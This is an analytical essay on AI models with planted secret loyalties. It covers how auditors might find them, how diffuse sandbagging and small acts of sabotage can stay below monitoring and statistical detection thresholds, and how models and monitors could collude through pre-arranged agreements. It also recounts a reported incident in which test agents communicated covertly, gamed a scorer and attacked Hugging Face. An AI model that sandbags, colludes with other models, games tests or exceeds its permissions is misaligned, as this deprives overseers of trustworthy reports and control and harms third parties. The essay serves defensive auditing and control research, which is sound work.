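A backdoor's trigger could be almost anything, from a password to a topic of conversation, so nobody can list all the possibilities. Plausible principals, the people or groups a model might be loyal to, are easier to list. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests states, major companies, powerful individuals, terrorist organisations and AI labs. The list is long, but auditors can pick one candidate, such as a government, and test whether the model favours it. They have no comparable test for whether a model has any trigger at all. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the ability to test for likely principals a "distinct but tractable defensive foothold", which emergent misalignment doesn't offer.

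The advantage comes from a goal's content, not its origin, a distinction that *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* also draws. A test for favouritism towards Elon Musk could have caught Grok 4 looking up his views, whether or not anyone at xAI had planned it. The same kind of test would miss planted behaviour that benefits nobody in particular, such as the way around DeepSeek's safety training.

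Auditors can decide whom to put on the list by considering who might plant a loyalty and why. Banerjee and Aarne give geopolitical competition, intelligence collection and sabotage as motives for states, so a state would probably make a model loyal to itself or its leader. Insiders may act out of ideology, because of a personal grievance, or because a foreign government recruited them. A recruited insider may make the model loyal to that government, while an employee who only wants revenge may not make it loyal to anyone. Forethought argues in its report on coups that the leaders of AI projects are the greatest risk, especially if they have replaced their employees with AI systems loyal to them. A chief executive could then order those systems to make the next generation loyal too, without any other person knowing. The company's own leaders should therefore be near the top of the list, though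 auditors who work for them may find it awkward to put them there.

An attacker could try to avoid the list by choosing an obscure principal. But a loyal model needs information about who its principal is and what they want. Ordinary training data contains a lot about heads of state, but an attacker would probably have to add data about a little-known businessman, and somebody might notice it.

To detect loyalty to a particular person, auditors have to check whether the model treats that person differently. Knowledge of the person isn't evidence of loyalty, because every capable model can describe famous people. One way to check is a matched comparison, in which auditors make the same request about several similar people and change only the name. They could, for example, ask the model to summarise the evidence of corruption against each of ten heads of government. If the summaries are thorough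 for nine of them but leave out the worst allegations against the tenth, the auditors should look more closely at the tenth.

However, even an ordinary model treats some leaders more favourably than others. Suppose auditors score how favourably a model treats each of 200 leaders, and an ordinary model's scores follow a bell curve. About five leaders will score more than two standard deviations above average without any planted loyalty. If someone plants a loyalty that raises an average leader's score by two standard deviations, that leader won't stand out. But if the auditors already suspected a loyalty to this leader, the same score would be fairly good evidence of it, because only about 1 in 44 leaders would score that high without one.

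*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* warns that each check also takes more work. An auditor can test a suspected trigger by entering it and seeing what the model does, but testing a suspected loyalty requires many conversations on different subjects, and the auditor then has to decide whether any favouritism is systematic or just noise.

Some methods for finding backdoors may not work on loyalties either. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a model give a particular answer. An unusually small change suggests that someone built in a shortcut to that answer, so auditors can find a backdoor without guessing its trigger. A loyal model whose behavior depends on the details of each situation may have no such shortcut.

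### Five levels of knowledge

The models that Lamerton and Roger built encourage users to take extreme actions, but only if the users already have extreme views and the actions would help one particular politician. The researchers tested five levels of knowledge to see how much auditors need to know to discover this.

| Level | What the auditors know | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective |
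| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | The principal, the condition that activates the loyalty, and the resulting behaviour |
| 3 | The same as level 2, plus the activating condition | The principal and the behaviour |
| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the principal | The condition and the behaviour |
| 5 | The principal, the condition and the behaviour | Confirmation that the loyalty exists |

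An audit of a model that nobody suspects would start at level 1 or 2. Auditors with a tip about a particular person would start at level 4. Level 5 isn't a realistic starting point, but it shows the best these methods can do.

At each level, the researchers ran two kinds of audit. For the first, they wrote 10 fixed prompts for each of five techniques and collected three answers to each prompt, for a total of 150 answers per model. The techniques were asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of a private note for it to continue, having it continue raw text without the usual chat format, and letting it write both sides of a conversation with a user. An AI judge flagged answers that seemed to reveal the loyalty, and the researchers checked every flagged answer by hand.

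For the second kind, they ran the automated tool Petri 20 times on each model at each level of auditor knowledge, with instructions that matched that level. They scored the conversations with Petri's judges and also read them to see whether the model had shown the loyalty.

The researchers who wrote the prompts knew what they had planted, whereas the 2025 auditing game was blind. If that knowledge influenced the prompts, it probably made the loyalty easier to find.

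### Fixed prompts found nothing without a name

The table shows how often each of the three main models revealed the loyalty.

| Size of model | Fixed prompts, levels 1 to 3 | Fixed prompts, level 4 | Fixed prompts, level 5 | Automated audits, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0 of 450 | 7 of 150 | 7 of 150 | 8 of 20 |
| 7 billion weights | 0 of 450 | 5 of 150 | 20 of 150 | 10 of 20 |
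| 32 billion weights | 0 of 450 | 9 of 150 | 25 of 150 | 8 of 20 |

The fixed prompts never revealed the loyalty at the first three levels. Auditors at level 3 knew exactly what kind of user would activate it, but the user also has to want to help the right politician. Once the auditors knew the politician, the highest detection rate for any technique on any model was 17% (5 of 30 answers), which came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

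An audit can be useful even if few answers reveal a loyalty. If 3.3% of answers reveal it and the answers are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 150 answers will. Repeated answers to the same 10 prompts aren't fully independent, but an auditor who knows the right name would still have a good chance of seeing signs of the loyalty.

The harder part would be knowing which answers to believe. Models often invent a hidden objective when an auditor's question suggests that they have one. Across all the models, the AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71, because they required an answer to name the right politician, condition and behaviour. Real auditors wouldn't have the correct description to compare with, so they would need to follow up on false confessions too.

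In their research agenda, Kwon and colleagues overstate these results. They write that direct questioning never succeeded, even when auditors had been told the broad structure of the loyalty. This is true at the first three levels, but in the paper's results, once auditors knew the principal, direct questioning succeeded in 10% of answers from the smallest model, 17% from the middle one and 10% from the largest. At level 5, it succeeded in 33% of answers from the largest.

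Kwon and colleagues may have relied on an earlier write-up of the same study, in which direct questioning did fail at every level. That version had only 10 answers per technique, model and level. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because at rates like those in the paper, all 30 direct questions across the three main models would fail only about 2% of the time. The models or the tests may have changed between the two versions.

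AuditBench gives some reason to think that auditors can find favouritism without knowing whom to suspect. Sheshadri and colleagues did not tell their agent which group the model favoured. The agent rarely noticed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers through ordinary chat. When it used a tool that had the model write the user's messages in many different situations, it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

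Lamerton and Roger tried a similar technique and found nothing at the first three levels, but they started from only 10 handwritten openings, so weak tools may explain some of these failures. The loyalty in their study was also narrower, appearing only with users who held extreme views, whereas anyone who mentions working at Anthropic can set off the AuditBench behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but thinking of the right one is hard. A list of principals helps by giving auditors hypotheses to check.

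### Is the model loyal, or just willing to help?

The automated audits also failed at the first three levels. The loyalty never appeared in Petri's conversations, and Petri scored the loyal models about the same as the original models. At level 4, knowing the principal made little difference to the scores. In the earlier write-up, most of the loyal models looked more benign than the originals, so a company that compared the two might have preferred the loyal one.

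At level 5, the three main models showed the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the audits. This is weak evidence that the audits detected loyalty, because the original version of the smallest model, which had no loyalty to reveal, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. Small models are often bad at refusing harmful requests, and Petri was playing the politician's angry supporters, who wanted help with something extreme. A model that helps anyone who asks will also help these supporters, which looks like loyalty.

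Matched comparisons can separate loyalty from a general willingness to help. If a model is just bad at refusing, it should also help people who want to take extreme action for a different politician. These comparisons don't require a clean copy of the model, so a customer with only the finished model could run them.

Lamerton and Roger tested this on the 7-billion-weight model by repeating the level 5 audits with the names of four other politicians. Petri gave noticeably higher scores for the real principal on three of its four measures. With the fixed prompts, the model seemed to reveal a loyalty to the real principal in 18% of answers and to each of the others in 4% to 8%. Each percentage comes from 50 answers, so the difference between 18% and 8% is nine answers against four, which could easily be chance. The result is more convincing because the real principal ranked above all four alternatives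 and both kinds of audit agreed.

At level 4, the same comparison with Petri showed no meaningful difference, because the model revealed its loyalty so rarely that there was almost nothing to compare. Auditors who know the principal but can't create the right situation may therefore wrongly clear the model.

Auditors also need to compare a suspected principal with some people who are similar and some who aren't. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* warns that a trained loyalty may generalise in ways the attacker didn't intend. The model trained on simpler data shows how this could confuse an audit, because it sometimes served the wrong politician. It showed the loyalty in 77% of conversations where it should have. It did the same in 9 of 17 conversations about a politician who resembled the principal, but in none of 11 about one who didn't. If auditors compared the principal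 only with the similar politician, the difference might look like noise.

The same model also encouraged extreme action in 39 of 100 conversations where the user wanted to act against the politician. It seems to have learned to respond to extreme content about him in general. An auditor who saw only those 39 conversations might conclude that the model was loyal to his opponents.

### How much depends on these particular models?

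These models are all small and come from an older, openly available family, so the results may not transfer to frontier models. A frontier model would probably refuse more of the requests that the smallest model accepted, which would make real favouritism easier to see. The earlier write-up offers slight evidence for this, since Petri's scores at level 5 separated the largest loyal model from its original much more clearly than they separated the smaller loyal models from theirs. But a more capable model might also recognise that it is being audited, or pursue its principal's interests in subtler ways than encouraging violence.

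The samples are small too. If a model shows the loyalty in 8 of 20 audits, the true rate could be from about 22% to 61%, so the difference between 40% and 50% is too small to show which model was easier to catch. If a single technique has zero successes in 30 answers, its true rate could still be as high as 11%, though the zeros are stronger evidence when all five techniques are combined.

Lamerton and Roger used no white-box tools, and they think such tools might succeed where theirs failed. *LoyalLens*, an unreviewed project by 2vane, reports perfectly separating loyal models from clean ones with internal access. However, the method needed a closely matched clean model, and its findings about one principal didn't carry over to another.

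### What would a systematic search cost?

Auditors who don't know the principal could try every name on their list. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible principal together with each plausible activating condition, and looking for a pair where the model behaves unusually. The number of audits is

principals × conditions × audits per pair

Suppose there are 200 principals and 50 conditions, and each pair needs 20 audits, as many as the researchers ran for each model at level 5.

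| What the auditors already know | Pairs to test | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the principal nor the condition | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| The condition | 200 | 4,000 |
| The principal | 50 | 1,000 |
| Both | 1 | 20 |

Knowing the condition reduces the search effort by a factor of 50. At level 3, that knowledge didn't help the auditors in the experiment at all, but they weren't working through a list of names. With such a list, they could have reached the right name, which would effectively have put them at level 5.

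Lamerton and Roger call an exhaustive search "computationally prohibitive" even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. This is probably right for a small research group, but it is less clear for a large AI company. If each audit cost $1 in computing, 200,000 audits would cost $200,000, very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Reading the results would be harder. At five minutes per conversation, one person would need about eight years of full-time work. The company would want to automate the reading, but Petri's scores didn't consistently distinguish the 7-billion-weight loyal model from its original, even at level 5. The difference became clear only when people read the conversations.

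Searching in stages would take less work. The auditors could run three audits on each pair, 30,000 in total, and investigate further only if the model seemed loyal in at least one. If a real loyalty appears in 40% of audits of the right pair, this would catch it 78% of the time. But the method works only if models with no real loyalty rarely seem loyal. If a model seemed loyal in 70% of the audits for every pair, the auditors would have to investigate 97% of the pairs.

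Spending more on a search doesn't help if the model shows no loyalty when the right pair is tested. Lamerton and Roger also made three models by mixing the loyalty data into a much larger amount of ordinary data. These models showed the loyalty in more than half of the test conversations where they should have. But in 20 automated audits of each model at level 5, one model showed it three times and the other two never did. A search of all 10,000 pairs would have included the correct one and still missed two of the three loyal models.

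The likely reason is that Petri's conversations were too different from the ones the models had learned from. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make a loyalty that works in a wider range of situations. That would make the model more dangerous, but it should also make the loyalty easier to find for an auditor who guesses the right principal.

The figure of 50 conditions is also much more doubtful than that of 200 principals. Auditors can list powerful people and governments, but an attacker can choose any condition, including a password that no auditor would list. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* accepts that auditors are in a worse position when a loyalty needs a password. A loyalty that activates broadly should take fewer guesses to find, since any good opportunity to help the principal might trigger it, unless the model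 recognises the opportunity as a test.

Lamerton and Roger recommend that auditors start with the most worrying principals and use similarities between conditions to avoid testing them all. The training data might be a better place to start. An auditor who read the poisoned conversations that the researchers' data monitor found would learn both the politician's name and the kind of user who activates the loyalty, which would reduce the search from 200,000 audits to 20.

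## Can many small acts of sabotage escape notice?

If an audit misses a loyalty, the company has to rely on the safeguards around the running model. These work best against acts that are plainly wrong, such as copying the model's weights to an outside server. They work much less well against a model that deliberately makes mistakes slightly more often, because each mistake looks ordinary.

### One large act or many small ones

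A model that does harm through many small acts can succeed even if reviewers catch most of them. A reviewer who finds a bug fixes it and moves on, since every model writes bugs. A single catastrophic act would have to get past all the safeguards at once, and anyone who saw the attempt would probably recognize it as sabotage.

Repeated attempts help the defender only if someone can recognise them as deliberate. If monitors have a 0.01% chance of recognising each attempt, they have about a 10% chance of recognising at least one of 1,000.

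According to the secret-loyalties agenda, robust monitoring can restrict a disloyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. A model that chooses its own actions could switch to smaller ones, and an attacker who knows about the monitoring could design the planted sabotage to be small from the start.

Pushing a model from one large act of sabotage to many small ones usually helps the defender, but not always. Suppose one large act would do 1,000 units of harm and the safeguards stop it 95% of the time, so the expected harm is 50 units (these numbers are invented). If the model instead commits 10,000 small acts that each do 0.02 units of harm, and reviewers fix half of them, 100 units of harm remain. A red team that tried only the large act would miss the more harmful plan, so the range condition would fail.

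### A coding agent within the normal range

The fictional coding agent that Banerjee and Aarne describe does its damage through many small acts of sabotage. By late 2028 in their scenario, AI writes about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies, and a handful of agents write most of it. Chinese intelligence used to have to break into each system separately, but now it can reach software across the economy by tampering with one model. The agent inserts subtle errors in how programs check logins, handle memory or time their actions, which are errors that honest programmers also make.

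The agent's customers end up with more flaws than they would otherwise have had, but its flaw rate stays within the normal range for AI-written software because that range is wide. If ordinary agents introduce a flaw in 1% to 3% of tasks, an agent whose rate rises from 2% to 2.5% is still within that range.

A better test would compare the agent with an untampered version of itself, but the company doesn't know how that version would behave. For example, new models are supposed to improve. If honest training would have cut the flaw rate from 2% to 1.5%, a saboteur could keep it at 2%, and the company would see only that the rate hadn't fallen as hoped.

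In the scenario, much of the damage comes after the company discovers the tampering. Nobody can tell which code is safe, so every system updated in the previous nine months is suspect, and companies and the government have to rewrite years of infrastructure. A single large act of sabotage would at least give investigators one place to start.

### How Anthropic rates its own monitoring

The first of Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe is "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. In its February risk report, Anthropic gives examples such as writing buggy code, reporting fake data, spending too long on experiments and pursuing unpromising ideas. Each act is easy, but the model would have to sandbag very often to cause a catastrophe. It would also have to keep its safety research from becoming so much worse than its other work that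 someone investigated.

Anthropic rated monitoring a "weak" mitigating factor against many small acts of sabotage and a "moderate" one against targeted sabotage, where a model does its damage through a few well-chosen acts. If staff catch even a small share of those acts, they can look for the others and reverse most of the harm. Anthropic says its general argument for its safeguards, which is about a small number of serious acts, doesn't directly address diffuse ones.

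Anthropic thought it fairly likely that a model that regularly sandbagged would mention this in its written reasoning often enough to get caught. The exception is a task where it is obvious both why and how to do badly, because the model may not need to reason about sandbagging, and a monitor would then find no sign of it in the reasoning. Anthropic also wasn't confident that it could detect sandbagging by looking for research areas where the model did unusually badly, because the areas differ so much in difficulty.

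METR, an outside reviewer, had similar concerns. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes preliminary results indicating that Opus 4.5 and other recent models might sometimes evade monitoring competently with their reasoning turned off. METR also observed that Opus 4.6 often makes excuses for incomplete work, such as calling a result "directionally correct". If models make such excuses even when they aren't sabotaging anything, a saboteur's excuses won't stand out.

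By April, Anthropic believed that its monitoring had a high detection rate on individual transcripts for most of the risks from a coding agent, "with the exception of strategic sandbagging". Sandbagging is an exception partly because the system is built to find a few serious acts. An automated second stage discards 95% of the main monitor's alerts, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The main monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage didn't pass them on, probably because it concentrates on high-risk behaviour. A small bug would be even less likely to reach a researcher.

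Monitoring is one of four factors that Anthropic cites against this route. The last column of the table is an assessment of how well each would work against a planted goal.

| Mitigating factor | February rating (Opus 4.6) | April rating (Mythos Preview) | If someone planted the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model probably has no inclination to sandbag | Strong | Moderate | No longer applies |
| People take part in the work and check it | Weak | Moderate | Still applies |
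| Monitoring | Weak | Weak | Still applies, perhaps less well |
| Training rewards good performance on similar tasks | Weak | Weak | May not affect a behaviour with a narrow trigger |

Anthropic has only ever rated one factor as strong, and a planted goal removes it. METR criticised Anthropic's reliance on this factor even for accidental misalignment. METR mostly agreed that diffuse sandbagging by Opus 4.6 added little risk, but didn't think the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to give strong assurance about the model's inclinations.

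METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% of use towards 100%. By April, Anthropic was monitoring most use of its models as agents. Wider coverage provides more data for statistical comparisons, but it doesn't make a deliberate bug easier to tell from an accidental one.

The main remaining defence is people who check the work for honest errors. They can limit the harm from sabotage without suspecting it. For projects that are an employee's main priority, Anthropic thinks sandbagging is unlikely to lead the company to fundamentally wrong conclusions, or to more than quadruple the time an experiment takes. That limit is loose, since a three-month experiment could take a year. Anthropic also expects human checking to offer less protection as models become more reliable.

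In August, Anthropic again made a separate safety argument for this route. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the argument is that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company could catch it. thezvi agrees that conscious sandbagging would probably be discovered over time and that its effects are unlikely to be a serious problem yet. But thezvi thinks the argument is overconfident, because a model may also underperform from a lack of motivation, which would be harder to catch.

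### How many tasks would it take to notice?

If no single mistake reveals the sabotage, a defender can still count mistakes. Suppose that an honest agent introduces a flaw in a fraction p₁ of its tasks and a suspect agent does so in a fraction p₂. To compare them, the defender needs about this many tasks from each:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 7.85 comes from two common choices for the test: a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agents are equally good, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table shows the results for an honest flaw rate of 2%.

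| Suspect agent's flaw rate | Tasks needed from each agent | Extra flaws in the suspect agent's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,140 | 23 |
| 3% | 3,800 | 38 |
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 69 |
| 2.1% | 315,000 | 315 |

A saboteur that adds fewer extra flaws per task adds more in total before the defender has enough data to notice. Halving the extra flaws per task roughly quadruples the number of tasks the defender needs, so the total roughly doubles. A low rate of sabotage is therefore reassuring only if the agent does few tasks or the remaining flaws do little harm.

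For a popular coding agent, identifying which tasks contain a flaw is harder than collecting enough tasks. An agent that completes 10,000 tasks a day would reach 13,800 in less than a day and a half. But if a reviewer needs half an hour for each task, checking the 27,600 tasks from the two agents would take one person more than seven years. If reviewers miss half the flaws, they see rates of 1% and 1.25% and need about twice as many tasks. AI reviewers would be much faster, but they would help only if they weren't cooperating with the saboteur.

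Over nine months, the same agent would complete about 2.7 million tasks. At a flaw rate of 2.5%, those tasks would contain 54,000 ordinary flaws and 13,500 extra ones. Even if ordinary code review removed 80% of both kinds, 2,700 of the extra flaws would remain among 10,800 ordinary ones. The company would have to look for all 13,500 remaining flaws, because it couldn't tell which ones were deliberate.

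Defenders can detect sabotage with far fewer tasks if they correctly guess where it happens. Suppose a quarter of the agent's tasks involve American software, and the agent's flaw rate is 4% on those tasks and 2% on the rest. Its overall rate is 2.5%, so detecting the sabotage by comparing it with an honest agent takes 13,800 tasks from each. Comparing the agent's tasks on American software with its other tasks takes only 1,140 of each and doesn't require an honest agent.

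The defender can test many ways of dividing the tasks. Testing 100 would produce about five false alarms at the usual threshold. A threshold strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5% raises the number of tasks needed from 1,140 to about 2,700. That increase is manageable as long as the right division is among the 100 and the condition is common enough to leave enough tasks to compare. Banerjee and Aarne point out that attackers could choose a rarer condition if they worried that the agent was misbehaving too often.

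A difference between groups also wouldn't prove sabotage. American software might be older or more complicated, so an honest agent would make more mistakes on it. The defender would need to compare tasks of similar difficulty, or give the same tasks to another model.

### Does it matter whether someone planted the goal?

A model with an accidental goal could commit the same kind of sabotage. In simulations that Bowman and colleagues describe, frontier models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. So this weakness doesn't show that control protects less well against planted goals than against accidental ones. It may protect about equally poorly against both.

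However, a planted loyalty may push errors in one direction. Banerjee and Aarne worry about intelligence analysts who rely on a model that consistently underestimates an adversary's capabilities. Suppose an honest model makes serious errors in 2% of its assessments, half too high and half too low. A model with a planted loyalty makes the same errors and also underestimates in another 0.5% of assessments, so 60% of its errors are underestimates. A defender would need about 194 errors to detect this imbalance with the same reliability as before. At an error rate of 2.5%, the defender would have to check about 7,800 assessments to find that many, compared with 27,600 tasks for the comparison of two agents.

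The test assumes that honest errors are balanced, which they may not be. If analysts usually underestimate adversaries, a model trained on their work may do the same. Defenders could check this by comparing the model's errors about one country with its errors about others, much as auditors make matched comparisons between possible principals.

A software flaw may give no sign of whom it is meant to help. A weakness in a bank's login system looks the same whether it helps China, a criminal gang or nobody. If the agent introduces flaws in all software equally, even comparing customers would show no difference between them. The principal could still benefit by searching for the flaws and using only those in systems it wants to enter.

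This makes one of Anthropic's reassurances less convincing for planted goals. The company argues that rare, mild sandbagging might go undetected but is unlikely to create much risk, while frequent, severe sandbagging would very probably be detected. That is plausible for research, where a few extra bugs cause a small delay. But the harm from software flaws depends on more than their number, because a principal trying to get into a particular system may need only one.

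Anthropic says its safeguards would be somewhat less effective if a competent person had poisoned the training data, because the poisoned data could contain detailed instructions about which actions to take. It thinks such an attempt on Mythos Preview was very unlikely. In February it had pointed out that a model with detailed plans would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker hadn't foreseen. Having to adapt hinders complicated plots more than small acts of sabotage, which need little planning.

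Several of these problems occur together in another of Anthropic's routes to harm, in which a model influences important government decisions by choosing what information officials see over many interactions. Anthropic rated monitoring as weak there too. It thought the model's lack of suitable goals was largely enough to rule out the risk, except where an adversary had planted a backdoor. It had seen no successful example of this and thought success unlikely, but it knew too little about how governments use its models to be confident that its tests would catch a backdoor. The government is better placed to check for biased errors, because it has the model's assessments and may eventually learn which ones were wrong.

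## What if planted models have agreed in advance how to cooperate?

An AI monitor is no help if it cooperates with the model it is supposed to check. Two models that became misaligned by accident would have to work out how to cooperate as they went along, but an attacker who planted a goal in both the model and its monitor could have given them a way to cooperate in advance.

### Why an arrangement helps

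A model that has picked up a bad goal by accident and tries to get a flaw past a monitor can't tell whether the monitor shares its goal. If the monitor doesn't, it will report the attempt. A monitor that does share the goal has a similar problem. Companies test monitors with staged attacks, so a monitor that ignores every attack will soon fail a test. It has to ignore the real attacks and report the staged ones, and a good tester makes the two hard to tell apart.

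An arrangement set up in training could solve both problems by teaching each model that the other will cooperate and how to recognise a real attempt. The models would then have very little left to communicate.

In the argument for control, the red team looks for the hostile behaviour, p, that does the most harm. If the monitor may be hostile too, the red team also has to choose the monitor's behaviour, m, and the claim becomes

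L(p, m, S) ≤ ε for every pair (p, m) in the test

A red team that tells two models to cooperate, but not how, tests only the methods they can improvise. Suppose an honest monitor misses 10% of attacks. If improvising models manage to cooperate on 20% of the attacks it would otherwise catch, the monitor misses 28% in total. If the models use an arrangement made in advance that works on 90% of those attacks, it misses 91%. A company that had tested only improvisation would badly underestimate the risk.

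A worst-case test can cover this kind of cooperation, because the red team can choose a plan and give it to both models before the test starts. The result then applies to planted models too, unless an attacker finds a better plan than the red team's. So planted cooperation doesn't defeat control in principle, but anyone relying on a control evaluation should ask whether the red team could give both models a plan. A company could also assume that the monitor never flags anything the hostile model does, and check whether the other safeguards are enough. That assumption is very pessimistic, and a company that relies mostly on AI monitors would fail the check.

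Arranging cooperation in advance increases the risk of discovery, because the attacker has to plant the arrangement in more than one model. If an audit has a 20% chance of exposing it in any one model, and the chances are independent, auditing three models gives a 49% chance of exposing it. The real figure is probably lower, because an arrangement that is well hidden in one model is likely to be well hidden in the others.

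### How much does a second monitor add?

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, they both miss the same attack 1% of the time. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone has compromised both of them, so that they ignore all of that person's attacks. The chance that they miss an attack is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 6%. Adding more monitors of the same kind barely reduces this.

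| Number of monitors | Attacks missed if they fail independently | Attacks missed with a 5% chance that someone compromised them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

With two monitors, halving the chance of compromise to 2.5% would cut the share of attacks missed to about 3.5%, which would help much more than adding a third monitor.

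Repeated attacks don't make the company much more likely to catch the model either. If each attack had an independent 6% chance of getting through, three in a row would all get through only about 0.02% of the time. The actual figure is 5%, because compromised monitors miss all three. Anthropic's argument that it would probably catch a model that tries many times therefore depends on the monitors not being compromised.

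The chance that the monitors are compromised is hard to measure by testing. If the company stages 1,000 attacks, about 10 should get past both monitors if they fail independently. Compromised monitors would give the same result, because the staged attacks don't follow the attacker's arrangement. Ordinary shared blind spots are easier to find, because if the second monitor misses half of the roughly 100 attacks that the first one misses, about 50 will get past both.

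### What Anthropic checked

Anthropic used Claude models extensively to grade and monitor Claude Opus 4.6 during training and testing. In its February risk report, Anthropic considers whether these models could have systematically helped Opus 4.6 hide a dangerous goal, and finds this unlikely.

Its best evidence comes from researchers who spent tens of hours reading transcripts from key settings. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores. They didn't find many important cases that the AI graders had missed, and they found no signs of deliberate tampering. This evidence is also relevant to a planted agreement to cooperate, because a person reading a transcript can see what the model did even if the monitor ignored it. But the readers may never see a rare event, and they read only a handful of transcripts from SHADE-Arena,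 the test that gives a model an innocent task and a secret harmful one.

Anthropic also ran several small tests of whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It saw nothing concerning, though it relied largely on the older Opus 4.5 to grade the results. Using the older model gives some independence, because an arrangement that someone planted only in Opus 4.6 would be absent from Opus 4.5, but it gives less if both models were trained on the same poisoned data. The tests may also never have created the situation that would trigger a planted arrangement.

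In a less direct test, Anthropic told its models that they were grading their own answers and checked whether this made them more favourable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 modestly favoured its own answers when quality was a matter of judgement, and the two Opus models effectively didn't. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental cooperation, which might start with models preferring their own work. But a model with a planted arrangement could grade its own answers fairly and still ignore one particular attack.

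Anthropic also thinks Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be able to secretly pass complex plans to other copies. It expects, "without direct evidence", that the model doesn't generally hide encoded content in its output. Even if this is right, it mainly limits improvised cooperation. An attacker can train the complicated part of the plan into the models beforehand, so they would need to communicate very little.

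### Cooperation that nobody planned

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack with ExploitGym, a test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

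The main exchange started on 8 July when an agent with an impossible task asked for help through a software service the agents shared. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon developed conventions for asking others to wait or objecting to a plan, and one agent gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

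Most of this effort went into fooling the test's automated scorer. The agents wrongly believed it would check how they got their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

As far as anyone knows, nobody planted this behaviour. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which METR understood was not a model organism built to show dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that "no human directed" the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work together on shared tasks. According to its technical report, OpenAI reviewed the agents' reasoning and found that they sometimes improvised ways to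 collaborate during training, and that the training then reinforced this.

METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so that explanation comes only from OpenAI. But an attacker would probably gain little by planting a habit of cheating together on tests.

Models with accidental goals may cooperate much better than one might expect, which would make planted and emergent misalignment less different in this respect. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. METR suggests that the agents already shared a lot of context because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. Copies of a model may therefore have something like an advance agreement on how to cooperate, even if nobody gave them one.

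However, the agents' cooperation was conspicuous. An earlier message board, which agents had used since May, was so busy that it helped cause an outage on 4 July. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the system wasn't running on these tests and OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Models with a planted arrangement might need few messages or none, which would give such a system much less to detect. The incident also involved agents helping one another, rather than a monitor helping the agents it was supposed to watch.

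Even when people noticed the messages, they didn't stop the agents. One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise how important it was. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to the test and the message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the test.

An attacker might not have to plant a goal in every model that takes part. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead because another agent had posted "GO". A single disloyal agent might be able to recruit ordinary ones in the same way. It probably couldn't recruit all of them, since some agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help whether or not someone planted the goal behind those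 instructions.

### Would monitors from different developers be independent?

METR's investigators faced the problem of independence themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out, and worried that reading about agents colluding might make the model more likely to collude too.

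METR did find a problem that doesn't require any lying. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second copy of the model review the case, but this helped very little, as the second copy suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

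Monitors from different developers would probably share fewer blind spots, and an attacker would have to compromise both companies. In its technical report, OpenAI recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal, so that an attacker has to get past all of them at once. Suppose again that each of two monitors misses 10% of attacks when honest and has a 5% chance of being compromised. The benefit of using two developers depends on how often the same attacker compromises both.

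| If an attacker has compromised one monitor | Chance that both are compromised | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other is no more likely to be compromised | 0.25% | 2.1% |
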